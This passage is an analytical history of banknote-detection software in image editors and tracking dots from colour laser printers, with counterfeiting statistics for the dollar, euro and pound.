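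Users soon found that Paint Shop Pro 8, a rival editor made by Jasc Software, also blocked banknotes. Murdoch and Laurie reported the same of printer software from Hewlett-Packard and scanner software from Canon in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (2004). The central banks did not formally announce the system until 9 March 2004, in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*, published by the Bank for International Settlements.

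Adobe did not know how Photoshop's detector worked, because the central banks supplied it as a sealed component whose code Adobe's programmers could not read. Connor told Wired, in *Currency Detector Easy to Defeat* (2004), that Adobe cared about whether it slowed the program, caused crashes or mistook a picture of someone's grandmother for a $20 bill. Adobe could test for all of these without seeing the code, but it could not tell its customers exactly which pictures the detector would refuse.

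After the story broke, the company was still trying to find out how distorted, clipped or small a banknote had to be before Photoshop would open it. On 16 January, Foster (2004) forwarded an email from someone asking this question. The writer had sent the Bank of Canada a link to a commercial photo library and asked roughly what share of such pictures people could still make with modern banknotes.

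### What Murdoch's tests showed

Murdoch could not read the detector's code either, so he used black-box testing, feeding it large numbers of images and recording which ones it refused. He first checked whether the software used the same rings as copiers. It accepted an image of part of a £10 note that contained every ring pattern he knew of. When he added one more column of dots at the edge, the software refused the image, and it still refused it after he covered the rings. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro also refused an image of the new $20 that contained no complete ring pattern. Murdoch concluded that the rings were neither necessary nor sufficient for detection, and that the software probably ignored them.

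The two editors also switched between accepting and rejecting images at exactly the same points, which suggested that they contained the same detector. The code contained the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock-market symbol. MacTech reported in *Photoshop CS uses anti-counterfeiting technology* (2004) that Digimarc had confirmed writing the software under contract to the central banks.

Murdoch then measured how much of a banknote the detector needed. He chose starting points 500 pixels apart on a scan of an English £20 note and found the smallest square at each point that still triggered a refusal. The two smallest were 319 and 320 pixels wide, each covering about 1.5 percent of the 3,524 by 1,906 pixel image. The next was 362 pixels wide, and some areas needed a much larger square. Murdoch and Laurie found that detection was strongest where the design used patterns of fine lines at varying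 angles, as one would expect if the signal were spread through the artwork. The CDS therefore differs from a copier that looks for a particular group of rings.

The software was quick to reject normal banknotes and to open ordinary pictures, but took a few extra seconds over borderline images. Murdoch guessed from this that it ran a series of tests and kept a running score. A very high score would lead to a refusal, a very low one would let the image open, and anything in between would go on to a slower, more accurate test. This would explain why customers noticed so little delay, since most pictures look nothing like a banknote and would need only the quickest test.

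Murdoch never managed to produce a false positive. False negatives, in which the software misses a real banknote, were much easier to find, and he thought the designers had deliberately favoured them. With any detector that works from a score, lowering the threshold catches more banknotes but also blocks more pictures of other things.

It makes sense to set the threshold high in a popular image editor. If a million people each opened ten ordinary pictures a day, an error rate of one in a million would block ten of those pictures daily. Blocking an ordinary picture annoys a paying customer, whereas missing a banknote leaves things as they were before the detector existed. Murdoch's result does not show how rare false positives were, because most of his published tests used banknotes and altered versions of them, and he did not say how many ordinary pictures he had tried.

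According to Murdoch, Adobe said it had rejected earlier versions of the detector because they produced too many false positives. Connor told Wired that Adobe had rejected them because they slowed Photoshop too much. Both reasons could be true, since Connor also listed false positives among Adobe's concerns. Adobe could refuse to include the software until it was good enough, which put pressure on the central banks to limit the inconvenience to honest users.

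### Complaints from artists and programmers

The most practical complaint was that Photoshop blocked lawful work. American law allowed people to reproduce banknotes in colour if the picture was one-sided, was either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size, and the files were destroyed afterwards. A designer making a poster of a giant $20 bill could meet all these conditions and still be unable to open the scan in Photoshop. Connor admitted this in a public statement, which a user reposted in *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking?*, a forum thread started by Larmon.

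The central banks responded by offering to supply approved images themselves. When Photoshop refused a banknote, it directed the user to rulesforuse.org, which listed each country's rules and where to get lawful images. In the United States this was not much help at first. *Currency Detector Easy to Defeat* describes the Bureau's images as low-resolution and stamped "SPECIMEN" in red. Anyone who needed something better had to write to the Bureau's director, and a reply usually took two weeks, which was too long for a newspaper with a same-day deadline.

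Other users were angry about the secrecy, or feared that Adobe would later block copyrighted or adult pictures. Stephen Burns, who led a Photoshop users' group in San Diego, objected to putting government powers into commercial software, as CRN reported in *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*. Connor replied that counterfeiting was a special case and that the central banks had no reason to restrict anything except banknotes. He also argued that the feature protected Adobe's own customers, who might otherwise receive fake notes. The central banks said the technology could not track what people did on their computers.

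These assurances were plausible, and Murdoch's published tests gave no sign that the software looked for anything except banknotes. But users could not check the code and had to trust the banks. They might have been more willing to trust them if the banks had announced the system before Photoshop customers discovered it.

Secrecy helps this kind of defence, as Armand's group recognised when it worried about people learning what the common mark was for. But the secrecy could not last once the CDS was in a popular program, because anyone with Photoshop could test different images. People started finding gaps almost as soon as they learned of the feature. Connor conceded that the feature was "probably not bulletproof" and that making it so would disrupt customers' work.

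A simpler weakness was that much software did not contain the detector. People could keep using older versions of Photoshop, which lacked it. Users in Larmon's forum thread also pointed to GIMP, a free, open-source image editor whose code anyone can read and change. Murdoch and Laurie noted that programs under the GPL, a common open-source licence, could not include the detector, because the licence requires the source code to be available. If the central banks published the detector's code to solve this, a forger could delete the check.

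Murdoch and Laurie also asked which software the requirement would cover. GIMP is an obvious candidate for a banknote detector, but general programming languages and operating systems can process images too. This mattered in practice because the European Union was then considering a law that would have covered any product capable of capturing or editing images for counterfeiting. They accepted, though, that gaps in open-source software might not matter much if the aim was only to stop casual forgers.

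That was close to the central banks' aim. In draft answers for the press, they described the CDS as a way to raise "the cost, time, and visibility" of counterfeiting on a computer, and as one of several protections on a note. A casual forger who sees a warning in Photoshop may well give up, especially if their home printer would also block the job. A determined forger will look for other software, as the National Research Council also concluded in 2006.

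The three checks are also less independent than they look. If a scanner, an editor and a printer all use the same detector, an altered image that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the others. Armand's group made a similar argument in 1995, when it wanted every copier to have two detectors based on different technologies. The computer system is partly protected against this if some machines also look for other features. Digimarc's patent application suggested combining the watermark with a search for visible features typical of banknotes, and the 1998 minutes also mention early work on detecting the common marks. Murdoch found no sign that the software he tested used the rings.

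Coverage also depended on the note. People in the forum thread found that Photoshop refused the new $20 but accepted older American notes. An issuer has to add the signal when it redesigns a note, so protection spreads only as new notes replace old ones. The slow pace of American redesigns delays this further.

### The system today

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) had 27 members in 2004 and now has 36, according to its *About CBCDG*. The members are central banks and note-printing authorities from 35 countries, plus the European Central Bank. The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union belong, but China and India do not.

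Digimarc still supplies the technology. In *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, Mitchell reported that the group had renewed its agreement two years early, on terms that run from January 2023 to the end of 2029. Digimarc (2026) reported that its service revenue fell from $16.0 million in 2024 to $14.1 million in 2025, and attributed the fall to a $1.8 million cut in the central banks' budget for the work.

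Photoshop still contains the CDS, and Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* tells customers that the system prevents them from opening detailed images of banknotes. Other products that contain it are harder to identify. In 2004 the Federal Reserve cited confidentiality agreements when it declined to say how many companies took part, and the central banks' draft answers also withheld the companies' names. Outsiders have therefore had to rely on company statements and their own tests. The products publicly linked to the system in 2004 were Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer software and Canon's scanner software, and the central banks said that all the major ink-jet manufacturers were adding it.

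## Tracking dots printed by colour laser printers

Banknote detection works only on documents whose issuers have added the right signal. Printers add tracking dots to every colour page, so they can help trace forgeries of any document, but the dots cannot prevent forgery.

### How the dots store a number

The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre across and about a millimetre apart, according to ScienceBlogs' *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts*. The pattern appears about 150 times on an A4 sheet, so a torn scrap or a page mostly covered in print can still contain a complete copy. Like the yellow rings on banknotes, the dots are hard to see on white paper, but look black under a blue lamp.

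The best-understood code comes from the Xerox DocuColor, a range of colour laser printers and copiers. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, collected sample printouts from the public and worked out what the dots meant. The team photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope, according to Cheung, in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. Decoding them took about a week and cost less than $1,000.

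EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, where each position either has a dot or is blank. The top row and leftmost column are used to catch reading errors, which leaves 14 columns of seven positions. From top to bottom, these positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a column's value is the sum of what its dots are worth.

| Column, from the left | What it encodes |
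|---|---|
| 1 | Error check for each row |
| 2 | Minute |
| 3 and 4 | Unused |
| 5 | Hour |
| 6 | Day |
| 7 | Month |
| 8 | Last two digits of the year |
| 9 | Unused |
| 10 | Separator, usually filled with dots |
| 11 to 14 | Serial number, two digits per column |
| 15 | Unknown, but always the same for a given printer |

Suppose column 2 has dots in the positions worth 32, 8 and 2. These add up to 42, so the page was printed at 42 minutes past the hour. The serial number works the same way, except that its columns run from right to left. A printer with the serial number 00654321 would have the values 00, 65, 43 and 21 in columns 14, 13, 12 and 11.

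The error check is a parity check, in which the printer fills or leaves blank the top position of each column to make the total number of dots in that column odd. Minute 42 has three dots, so the top position stays blank. Minute 43 would need a fourth dot, in the position worth 1, so the printer would add a fifth at the top.

The leftmost column likewise gives every row except the top one an odd number of dots. If a reader overlooks the dot worth 8 in column 2, they will count an even number of dots in both that column and that row, and the mistake must be where the two cross. Two mistakes may be impossible to locate, but the reader can then try another copy of the grid elsewhere on the page.

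Parity guards against misreading but does not prove that a code is genuine, because anyone who knows the layout can work out a valid set of dots for any serial number and date. The encoded date is only as accurate as the printer's clock.

Other manufacturers arrange their dots differently. *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), a set of conference slides on EFF's research, shows that Hewlett-Packard used a nearly square grid with no gaps between repetitions, while Canon's dots looked chaotic but still repeated. Some codes leave out the date. ScienceBlogs describes a copy shop owner who found a pattern of 18 dots that stayed the same whatever the time, date or content of the page, so it probably contains only the serial number.

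### Which printers add dots

The most detailed survey of individual models is EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, which the group no longer updates. Most of the colour laser printers it tested from Canon, Epson, Hewlett-Packard and Konica Minolta had dots. None of the 14 OKI models or four Samsung models did. Among the Xerox printers, every DocuColor on the list had dots, but almost none of the Phasers did.

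A page without visible dots may still have a tracking code. Documents that EFF obtained from the US government describe a later method that slightly moves dots the printer would print anyway. In 2017 EFF concluded that all recent commercial colour laser printers probably add some kind of tracking code. This is an inference from documents and older tests, since nobody outside the industry has shown how to read the newer marks.

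Ink-jet printers are the largest gap in tracking-dot coverage. As far as EFF knows, only colour laser printers and machines using similar technology deliberately print their serial numbers on the page. In 1999 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing was inviting proposals for a system to mark all colour ink-jet output, according to Slashdot's *IDs in Color Copies*, but EFF found no sign that ink-jet makers had adopted one. So tracking dots don't help against the many casual forgers who print banknotes on ink-jets. Laser printers that normally add dots also leave them out when printing in black and white, according to ScienceBlogs.

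### From a machine to a person

A serial number identifies a printer, but police need other records to find its owner. They first identify the manufacturer. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mainly on American and European government documents, describes how this worked in the 1990s. Manufacturers sent their codes each year to the Japanese copier makers' association, which compiled them for the police. An investigator scanned the suspect note into a program called BITMAP, which gave the manufacturer's name. By 1998 about 23 countries were receiving the program on floppy disks.

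The investigator then called the manufacturer, where a designated person looked up the machine for free. Some companies were slow to respond, and by 1997 the central banks' study group was collecting complaints about them. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* points out that a handful of companies made the working parts for many brands, so the brand on the case could also mislead investigators.

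The manufacturer's sales records then show which country and dealer it sent the machine to, and the dealer can name the shop that sold it, according to a Dutch news report that Indymedia UK (2005) reposted. Finding the buyer depends on the shop's records, a warranty card or a service contract. Large office copiers need regular maintenance, so the manufacturer often knows where they are. Someone who pays cash for a small laser printer and never registers it may leave no such record.

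The owner may not be the forger either. Slashdot described a case in which investigators traced counterfeit money to a copier at Columbia University that many people might have used. But if police already have a suspect's printer, they can use the dots without any sales records, by printing a page on it and comparing its dots with those on the forgery.

### The dots were public before 2004

People had been discussing serial numbers in colour copies for more than a decade by 2004, the year many accounts say the dots became publicly known. ScienceBlogs, for example, credits a magazine article from that year with the first description.

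In October 1993 a member of Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy, followed up a trade magazine story by phoning a Canon dealer. According to *Canon copiers* (XXCLARK, 1993), the dealer said that all of Canon's colour copiers had always marked their output with the machine's serial number, and that Canon could recover it from copies of banknotes, photographs and food stamps. Two of the older models did this but had no banknote detection, so Canon apparently started marking copies before it started blocking copies of banknotes. In 1998 the head of the Secret Service's counterfeit division told Congress about the codes at a public hearing.

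Slashdot, a technology news site, discussed the subject in December 1999 after an article in the online newsletter Privacy Forum. The editor wrote that the practice was no secret. Several readers still refused to believe it, and one called the idea of a hidden function "just too over-the-top". Others thought that investigators must be matching scratches on the copier's glass.

Attention to the codes in 2004 began with a Dutch police investigation in October. In November PC World published an article by Jason Tuohey, which a forum user reposted as *laser printed pages now can track you like a license plate*. Crean, a researcher at Xerox, told Tuohey that the company had developed the first code about 20 years earlier because several countries were worried about letting it sell colour machines there. The press coverage made many more people aware of the codes, and EFF's work the following year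 let anyone with a DocuColor printout read one.

### Train tickets and a leaked report

The Dutch case concerned a gang that railway police suspected of forging tickets on a large scale. Ed Kraszewski, a spokesman for the national police, said officers knew the tracing method and had used it successfully before, but would not say in which cases. Anonymous sources linked the method to the ticket gang. The report shows that police used the dots to investigate crimes other than counterfeiting money, but it does not say whether the dots led to an arrest.

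The best-known case is also the one in which the dots' role is most doubtful. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret report from the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. The scan contained tracking dots, which a security researcher read with EFF's decoder, but police had already arrested Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, for leaking the report.

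The affidavit explaining how the government identified Winner never mentioned the dots, as EFF pointed out soon after the arrest. According to Sophos, a computer security company, the affidavit cited an internal audit. Many people still concluded that the dots had given Winner away, and The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) states as fact that they helped. Investigators might have used the dots without saying so, but an agency that can check who has printed a document on its own network has little need for them.

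According to ScienceBlogs, the dots "presumably" helped to convict three other people: an arsonist in Berlin, a militant Islamist and someone who sent threatening letters.

### The Pokémon cards from 2024

The strongest public evidence comes from collectable cards. In 2024 hundreds of Pokémon cards were offered for sale as prototypes from the game's development in the 1990s. The grading company CGC had certified them. Such companies judge a card's condition and authenticity and seal it in a plastic case. CGC Cards (2024) said it had worked closely with Takumi Akabane, one of the game's original developers, to verify the cards. One of them sold for $204,000.

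On 26 January 2025 a collector using the name pfm posted scans of several cards on a discussion forum. Some had faint yellow dots, and pfm read the date on one as 29 June 2024, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Millions of dollars of prototype Pokémon cards may have been fake*. In a grid like the DocuColor's, the year 2024 needs two dots in the year column, worth 16 and 8. Collectors also found a different pattern, 16 positions by 24, on another group of the cards, as one of them explained in *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024*.

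CGC responded five days after pfm's post. In a statement quoted in Kotaku's *Vintage Pokémon Card Collecting World Rocked By A Possible Flood Of Fakes* (2025), it said it was aware of reports "questioning the authenticity" of some prototypes and was conducting "a comprehensive investigation". It required owners to return all affected cards, which it said made up less than 0.03 percent of those it had graded. According to Stern in *CGC recalls more than 1,500 Pokémon cards amid forgery investigation*, the recall list had 1,561 certification numbers.

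The statement did not say that any card was fake. Several collectors later wrote in the forum thread that CGC had found their cards inauthentic and approved full refunds. These are customers' own accounts, but they agree with each other, and a grading company has little reason to give refunds for genuine cards.

This is the clearest known example of a built-in mark exposing a forged document. The date in the dots was enough, so nobody had to trace the printer or ask a manufacturer for records. An ordinary buyer could check the date because EFF and others had published how to read the dots. The expert certification had failed, but the mark had survived without the seller's cooperation.

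A date of 2024 in the dots rules out a card from 1996, but a card without dots isn't necessarily genuine, because a forger could have used an ink-jet printer. This forger may not have known about the dots, but anyone who has followed the story since has good reason to use a different printer.

### The Dresden study and its masking tool

In 2018 four computer scientists at the Technical University of Dresden (TU Dresden) published the broadest study of the codes. They examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). The printers represented 106 models by 18 manufacturers. The study found four encoding schemes, which The Register lists as holding 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits. Each bit is a position that either has a dot or doesn't. The 98-bit scheme matches the DocuColor grid, which has 14 columns of seven positions. The Register calls all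 four schemes new, but Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018), in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, claimed to have discovered only one.

The researchers found no codes on pages from Brother, Samsung or Tektronix printers. However, EFF had seen dots from two Brother models, so a result for one machine may not apply to the whole brand.

Richter and colleagues were interested in the dots partly because the dots identify the individual machine, while the small irregularities in every printer's output usually identify only the model. The team wrote software that finds the dots in a scan, works out which scheme the printer used and decodes them.

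The same software can hide the code, either by cleaning the blank areas of a scanned page or by adding dots to a printout that make the original code meaningless. The second method works only if the software recognises the scheme, so it can't be relied on against newer marks that the software cannot detect. A page with scrambled dots may also attract suspicion, since an ordinary printer would not produce them.

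The researchers released the tool to protect whistleblowers, but forgers can download it too. It probably makes little difference to casual forgers, who would have to know about the dots before trying to hide them. A determined forger could already avoid the dots more simply by using an ink-jet printer.

### The privacy dispute

The main objection to tracking dots is that they apply to everyone. A printer marks a letter to a newspaper just as it marks a fake train ticket, and its owner normally cannot turn this off. In EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the lawyer Lee Tien compared the people at risk to the Soviet dissidents who passed round samizdat, banned writing on paper. Such movements need anonymous documents, and the dots make it easier for a government to find out who wrote them. FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy* likewise describes the laser printer as the modern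 printing press.

Critics also object that customers were not told about the dots. Xerox and Toshiba acknowledged the codes in some of their machines, but most manufacturers said little or nothing. EFF alleges that manufacturers had secret agreements with governments. Benjamin Mako Hill and others at the MIT Media Lab started the Seeing Yellow campaign, which described the dots as an attack on "free, anonymous speech", according to Dr. Dobb's. Escher, one of the Dresden researchers, argued that people expect rules about their digital data but do not realise that a sheet of paper can also identify them.

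The Secret Service replied that it used the codes only to investigate counterfeiting. Lorelei Pagano, the specialist who had shown Congress how to copy a banknote on a home computer, told PC World in 2004 that the agency learned something from the dots only when there had been a crime. Eric Zahren, a spokesman for the agency, defended the dots in a 2005 newspaper column, *Privacy worries?*, by pointing out that copiers and printers produced 56 percent of counterfeit money, up from 1 percent ten years earlier. This shows a growing problem, but the figure does not separate laser printers from ink-jets, which do not print tracking dots.

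Manufacturers said less. Xerox explained why it had introduced the code and indicated that only the Secret Service could read it, which stopped being true when EFF published its guide. Canon declined to comment to PC World. When the Dresden researchers asked manufacturers about the dots more than ten years later, most refused to answer. One suggested asking Germany's central bank and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, but neither could tell them anything useful.

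The Secret Service's assurance described its own policy, and EFF noted that no law prevented the government from using the dots for other purposes. Other police forces used them more widely. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that although the system was built to protect banknotes, by 2007 Europol, the European Union's police agency, was handling more tracing requests about documents than about forged euros. Many of those documents may also have been forgeries, so the figure is not evidence that police were using the dots to find whistleblowers.

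Tracking dots cannot deter people who have never heard of them, but the argument for secrecy is that forgers will avoid a printer if they know it marks their pages. A notice in the manual would have sent some determined forgers to other machines, but it might have persuaded some casual ones not to start. It would also have given honest customers a choice. In October 2004, two days after the Dutch ticket investigation became public, members of the Dutch parliament asked the economics minister for a list of the manufacturers involved, an explanation for the secrecy and a campaign to inform the public.

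## What counterfeiting figures show about these measures

Much of American counterfeiting moved to home printers in the same years that manufacturers were adding banknote detection and tracking dots to their machines. In 1995 digital equipment produced less than 1 percent of the counterfeits detected in the United States, according to the Federal Reserve and U.S. Treasury's *Counterfeit Deterrence*, and by 2002 the share was nearly 40 percent. The National Research Council put the share at 54 percent in 2005. In fiscal 2013 ink-jet and laser printers produced nearly 60 percent of the $88.7 million in counterfeit notes recovered in the country, according to Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014).

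These percentages do not all cover the same categories of notes. The Secret Service distinguishes "passed" notes, which somebody accepted as real, from "seized" notes, which police took before the forger could spend them. The 2005 share covers both, and the share for passed notes alone is 56 percent.

The 1995 share also seems to leave out colour copiers. The yearly figures for digital notes in the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 2* (2003) match the figures the Secret Service gave the U.S. House of Representatives for ink-jet notes alone. Forgers were already making $6 million to $8 million a year on copiers in 1992, so digital forgery started from a higher level than that share indicates. The table shows ink-jet notes passed in the United States, and its 2005 figure comes from the National Research Council.

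| Fiscal year | Ink-jet notes passed ($ million) | Share of all counterfeits passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 1996 | 0.8 | 3% |
| 1997 | 6.1 | 19% |
| 1998 | 17.1 | 43% |
| 1999 | 15.8 | 40% |
| 2000 | 18.5 | 47% |
| 2001 | 18.4 | 39% |
| 2002 | 15.6 | 36% |
| 2005 | 29.2 | 52% |

Ink-jet forgery grew almost a hundredfold in three years and then stopped growing for four. The Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) came too late to explain why the growth stopped, since the central banks announced it in 2000 and Photoshop did not include it until 2003. The redesigned $20 note issued in autumn 1998 could have helped, as could the rise in ink-jet arrests from 176 in 1996 to 2,618 in 1998.

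The value of counterfeit notes made on ink-jet printers nearly doubled between 2002 and 2005, while the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) was spreading. These totals show no obvious benefit from the software, though the value might have risen even faster without it, because people were also buying more printers.

### The $2 billion forecast

The 1993 committee's forecast of $1.6 billion to $2 billion for 2000 came from doubling the 1992 total every year. Eight doublings multiply the total by 256:

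$$\$7\text{ million}\times 2^{8}\approx \$1.8\text{ billion}$$

In fiscal 2000, people accepted $18.5 million in counterfeit notes made on ink-jet printers, about 1 percent of the forecast. Adding copier notes and police seizures would still leave the total far below the forecast, because all the counterfeits passed or seized in the United States that year, made by any method, came to $60.6 million, according to the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006). The Boston Fed's figure of $72 million for digital notes is higher than this total, so it must cover more than the United States or use a different definition, but it is still less than 5 percent of the forecast.

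The gap does not measure how well the defences worked. The National Research Council presented the doubling as an illustration of how large the problem could become, and any amount that doubles every year soon becomes implausibly large. Counterfeiting is also limited by the need to hand each note to a cashier who may refuse it, however good printers become.

### Why ink-jet notes outnumbered laser notes

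The most detailed public breakdown, which the Secret Service supplied to the National Research Council, is for fiscal 2005. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and cover only the United States.

| How forgers made the notes | Passed | Seized | Share of passed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-jet printer | 29.2 | 5.9 | 52% |
| Laser printer or colour copier | 2.2 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Offset press in the United States | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4% |
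| Offset press abroad | 21.2 | 1.3 | 38% |
| Intaglio press abroad | 1.4 | 5.1 | 2% |
| Total | 56.2 | 14.7 | 100% |

People accepted about 13 times as much counterfeit money printed on ink-jet printers as on laser printers and copiers. Ink-jet printers are not known to add tracking dots, so the safeguards may have kept forgers away from laser printers and copiers, but the difference alone does not prove it.

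In 1993 the National Research Council expected hidden serial numbers to be "an excellent deterrent against casual counterfeiting" once the public knew about them. But most people had not heard of the dots before the press coverage of late 2004, and fiscal 2005 began that October. Banknote detection is not a good explanation either, because by then many ink-jet printers also had the CDS.

Price explains the gap more simply. The 1993 committee estimated that by 1995 a colour ink-jet printer would cost $1,000 or less and a colour laser printer $4,000 to $5,000. It cited a forecast that ink-jets could make up as much as 95 percent of new colour printers, and the National Research Council predicted that they would become the casual forger's usual tool. In 2005 ink-jets accounted for 93 percent of the value of digital notes passed, roughly the share to expect if forgers just used whatever colour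 printer they had. The comparison is crude, since the 95 percent was a sales forecast from a decade earlier, but it shows that the gap could exist without any deterrence. The U.S. Treasury also expected laser forgery to increase as the printers became more affordable, which suggests that officials thought price was limiting it.

A third possibility is that the safeguards worked on copiers but forgers moved to other machines. Laser and copier notes, both passed and seized, totalled $2.9 million in 2005, less than half the 1992 figure for copiers, even though many more machines were in use. This drop is the best sign in these statistics that the copier measures achieved something. But ink-jet printers had meanwhile become a cheap alternative, and some forgers would have switched to them anyway. Digital forgery as a whole had grown to $38 million, so any forgery the safeguards prevented on copiers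 was small compared with the growth elsewhere.

Tracing might also have increased the share of counterfeit notes seized before anyone spent them. Police caught 26 percent of laser and copier notes at that stage, compared with 17 percent of ink-jet notes, as one would expect if tracking dots led investigators to the machines. However, the laser seizures were worth only $758,000, so one or two large raids could have produced the difference.

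Figures for individual brands would be a better test. If the dots deterred forgers, brands whose tested printers showed no dots, such as OKI and Samsung, should have accounted for more than their share of laser counterfeits. The Secret Service classifies every fake it receives by features that reveal its source, but the 2005 breakdown groups all laser printers and copiers together. The 2013 figure is even less useful because it combines laser printers with ink-jets.

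### How the 2006 committee rated banknote detection

The 2006 committee scored security features against each of its five classes of counterfeiter, on a four-step scale from low to high deterrence. The CDS received the highest score against one class, apparently hobbyists, and the lowest against another, apparently petty criminals, since the most primitive forgers use no digital equipment. A watermark had some value against all five classes and scored well against petty criminals.

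This reading fits the committee's view that such blocks deter casual forgers but not determined ones. The National Research Council also warned that badly designed blocks could seriously interfere with the equipment.

The committee described its ratings as highly qualitative. It based them on the tools available to each class, without measuring how many forgeries the software prevented. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the committee's own statistics, because the number of hobbyists had grown substantially even though the committee rated the software as working well against them. One likely reason is the software's incomplete coverage. The committee said that shops also had to stop accepting obvious fakes.

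A case reported by Nextgov shows that a determined forger needed little expertise. A woman pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 in fake notes over two years. She soaked $5 notes in degreaser, scrubbed off the ink with a toothbrush and dried the paper with a hairdryer. She then printed $50 and $100 designs on it with a Hewlett-Packard printer. Hewlett-Packard had put banknote detection in some of its printer software by 2004, so either her printer's software lacked it or the detection failed to stop her. Her notes also felt real because she used real banknote paper, and a redesign alone cannot prevent this while old notes remain in use.

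### How many counterfeits are in circulation

The Secret Service recorded $102 million in counterfeits passed in the United States in fiscal 2023, up from $39.7 million in 2000 (Judson, 2025, *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*). The 2023 total was about 30 cents per resident. Credit-card fraud cost more than a hundred times as much in 2021.

The yearly total is much larger than the amount in circulation at any moment, because fakes do not last long. Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, relates the two roughly as follows:

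$$\text{amount in circulation}\approx\text{amount passed per year}\times\text{average life in years}$$

If a counterfeit lasts one month on average, $102 million a year means about $8.5 million in circulation at any time, or about $25 million if it lasts three months. Judson favours an average of about a month, because Secret Service investigators find that fakes rarely survive more than a couple of transactions.

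A separate check comes from the Federal Reserve's sorting machines, which found 7.6 suspected counterfeits per million $100 notes in 2023. Applying this rate to the $100 notes thought to be in the United States gives $2.8 million to $8.5 million in fake $100s, depending on how many real ones are abroad. This estimate is probably too low, since shops and commercial banks remove most fakes before they reach the Federal Reserve. The Secret Service receives about 30 times as many counterfeits as the Federal Reserve finds.

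Combining the two sources, Judson concludes that about $15 million in counterfeits is probably circulating in the United States, or 1 note in 80,000. The upper limit is about $30 million, or 1 in 40,000.

An older Secret Service estimate, reported by the National Research Council in 2006, put the counterfeit money in circulation at up to five times what the authorities recovered each year. Judson's central estimate is far lower, at about a seventh of a year's recoveries. It is more convincing because it rests on two sets of records and a stated assumption about how long fakes last. But neither set of records includes fakes that people throw away. Members of the council's 2006 committee agreed that they would rather destroy a counterfeit, or keep it as a souvenir, than contact the authorities.

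The Treasury's estimate for 2005 was about 1 note in 10,000, so the new estimate looks like an eightfold improvement, but part of the change comes from Judson's greater confidence that counterfeits disappear quickly. If half of all dollars are in the United States, as Judson assumes for simplicity, the value of counterfeits passed fell by only about half, from about $176 per million dollars in 2001 to $89 in 2023.

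Even this fall is hard to interpret, because the value of counterfeits passed rose, but the amount of genuine cash rose faster, from about $540 billion to $2.3 trillion worldwide. Demand for cash grows when people are worried, and it surged during the Covid-19 pandemic. Banknotes that people hoard still count as cash in circulation, so they lower the counterfeiting rate without preventing any forgery.

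People still accept crude counterfeits. According to Judson, nearly 90 percent of counterfeit notes of $20 or less are low-quality. These usually come from ink-jet printers or copiers, and someone with minimal training could spot them. At the 1998 congressional hearing, the Secret Service displayed $50,000 in computer-printed notes that people in Newark, New Jersey, had accepted in one month. The agency's Dennis Lynch said many of them "frankly should not have been accepted".

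### The dollar, the euro and the pound

In 2006 the National Research Council compared counterfeiting rates using figures that De La Rue, a British banknote printer, had presented to it in 2005. The rates were 5 counterfeits per million notes for the US dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. The council concluded that the US dollar had one of the lowest rates of any major currency.

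The comparison is not reliable. The American figure equals the rate at which the Federal Reserve's sorting machines found fakes in 2002, after shops and banks had already removed most of them. Canada's official rate counts all the fakes passed in a year. If the euro and sterling rates do the same, they will look higher than the American one even where counterfeiting is equally common. The U.S. Treasury calculated that people worldwide accepted about $1 in fake dollars for every $12,400 in circulation in 2005, or about $80 per million. This is close to the euro rate, although the euro rate counts notes rather than their value.

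The Canadian number is also doubtful because it is more than twice the peak that Canada's police recorded. The euro and sterling rates are therefore best read as rough estimates for the mid-2000s. The euro rate also predates the newer notes, which came into use from 2013.

### Why nobody has separated the causes

The $100 note provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. After the 1996 redesign, old and new designs circulated together, so the same police forces, shops and printers affected both. In 2001 the Federal Reserve found 200 counterfeits per million old-design $100 notes and 35 per million new-design notes, according to the U.S. Treasury.

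The counterfeiting rate was more than 80 percent lower for the new design than for the old, but that difference isn't a fair measure of the redesign's effect because forgers could choose which design to copy. As genuine old notes disappeared, forgers moved to the new design. The Federal Reserve found $20,000 in fake new-design $100s in 1996 and $4.9 million in 2001. Its total for both designs rose from $6.8 million to $7.4 million over the same period, then fell to $5 million in 2002. The redesign probably helped, because the number of genuine notes the Federal Reserve checked grew by more than 40 percent between 1996 and 2002 while the number of fakes fell. The overall rate dropped by about half, which is a fairer measure of the improvement, but it also reflects everything else that changed.

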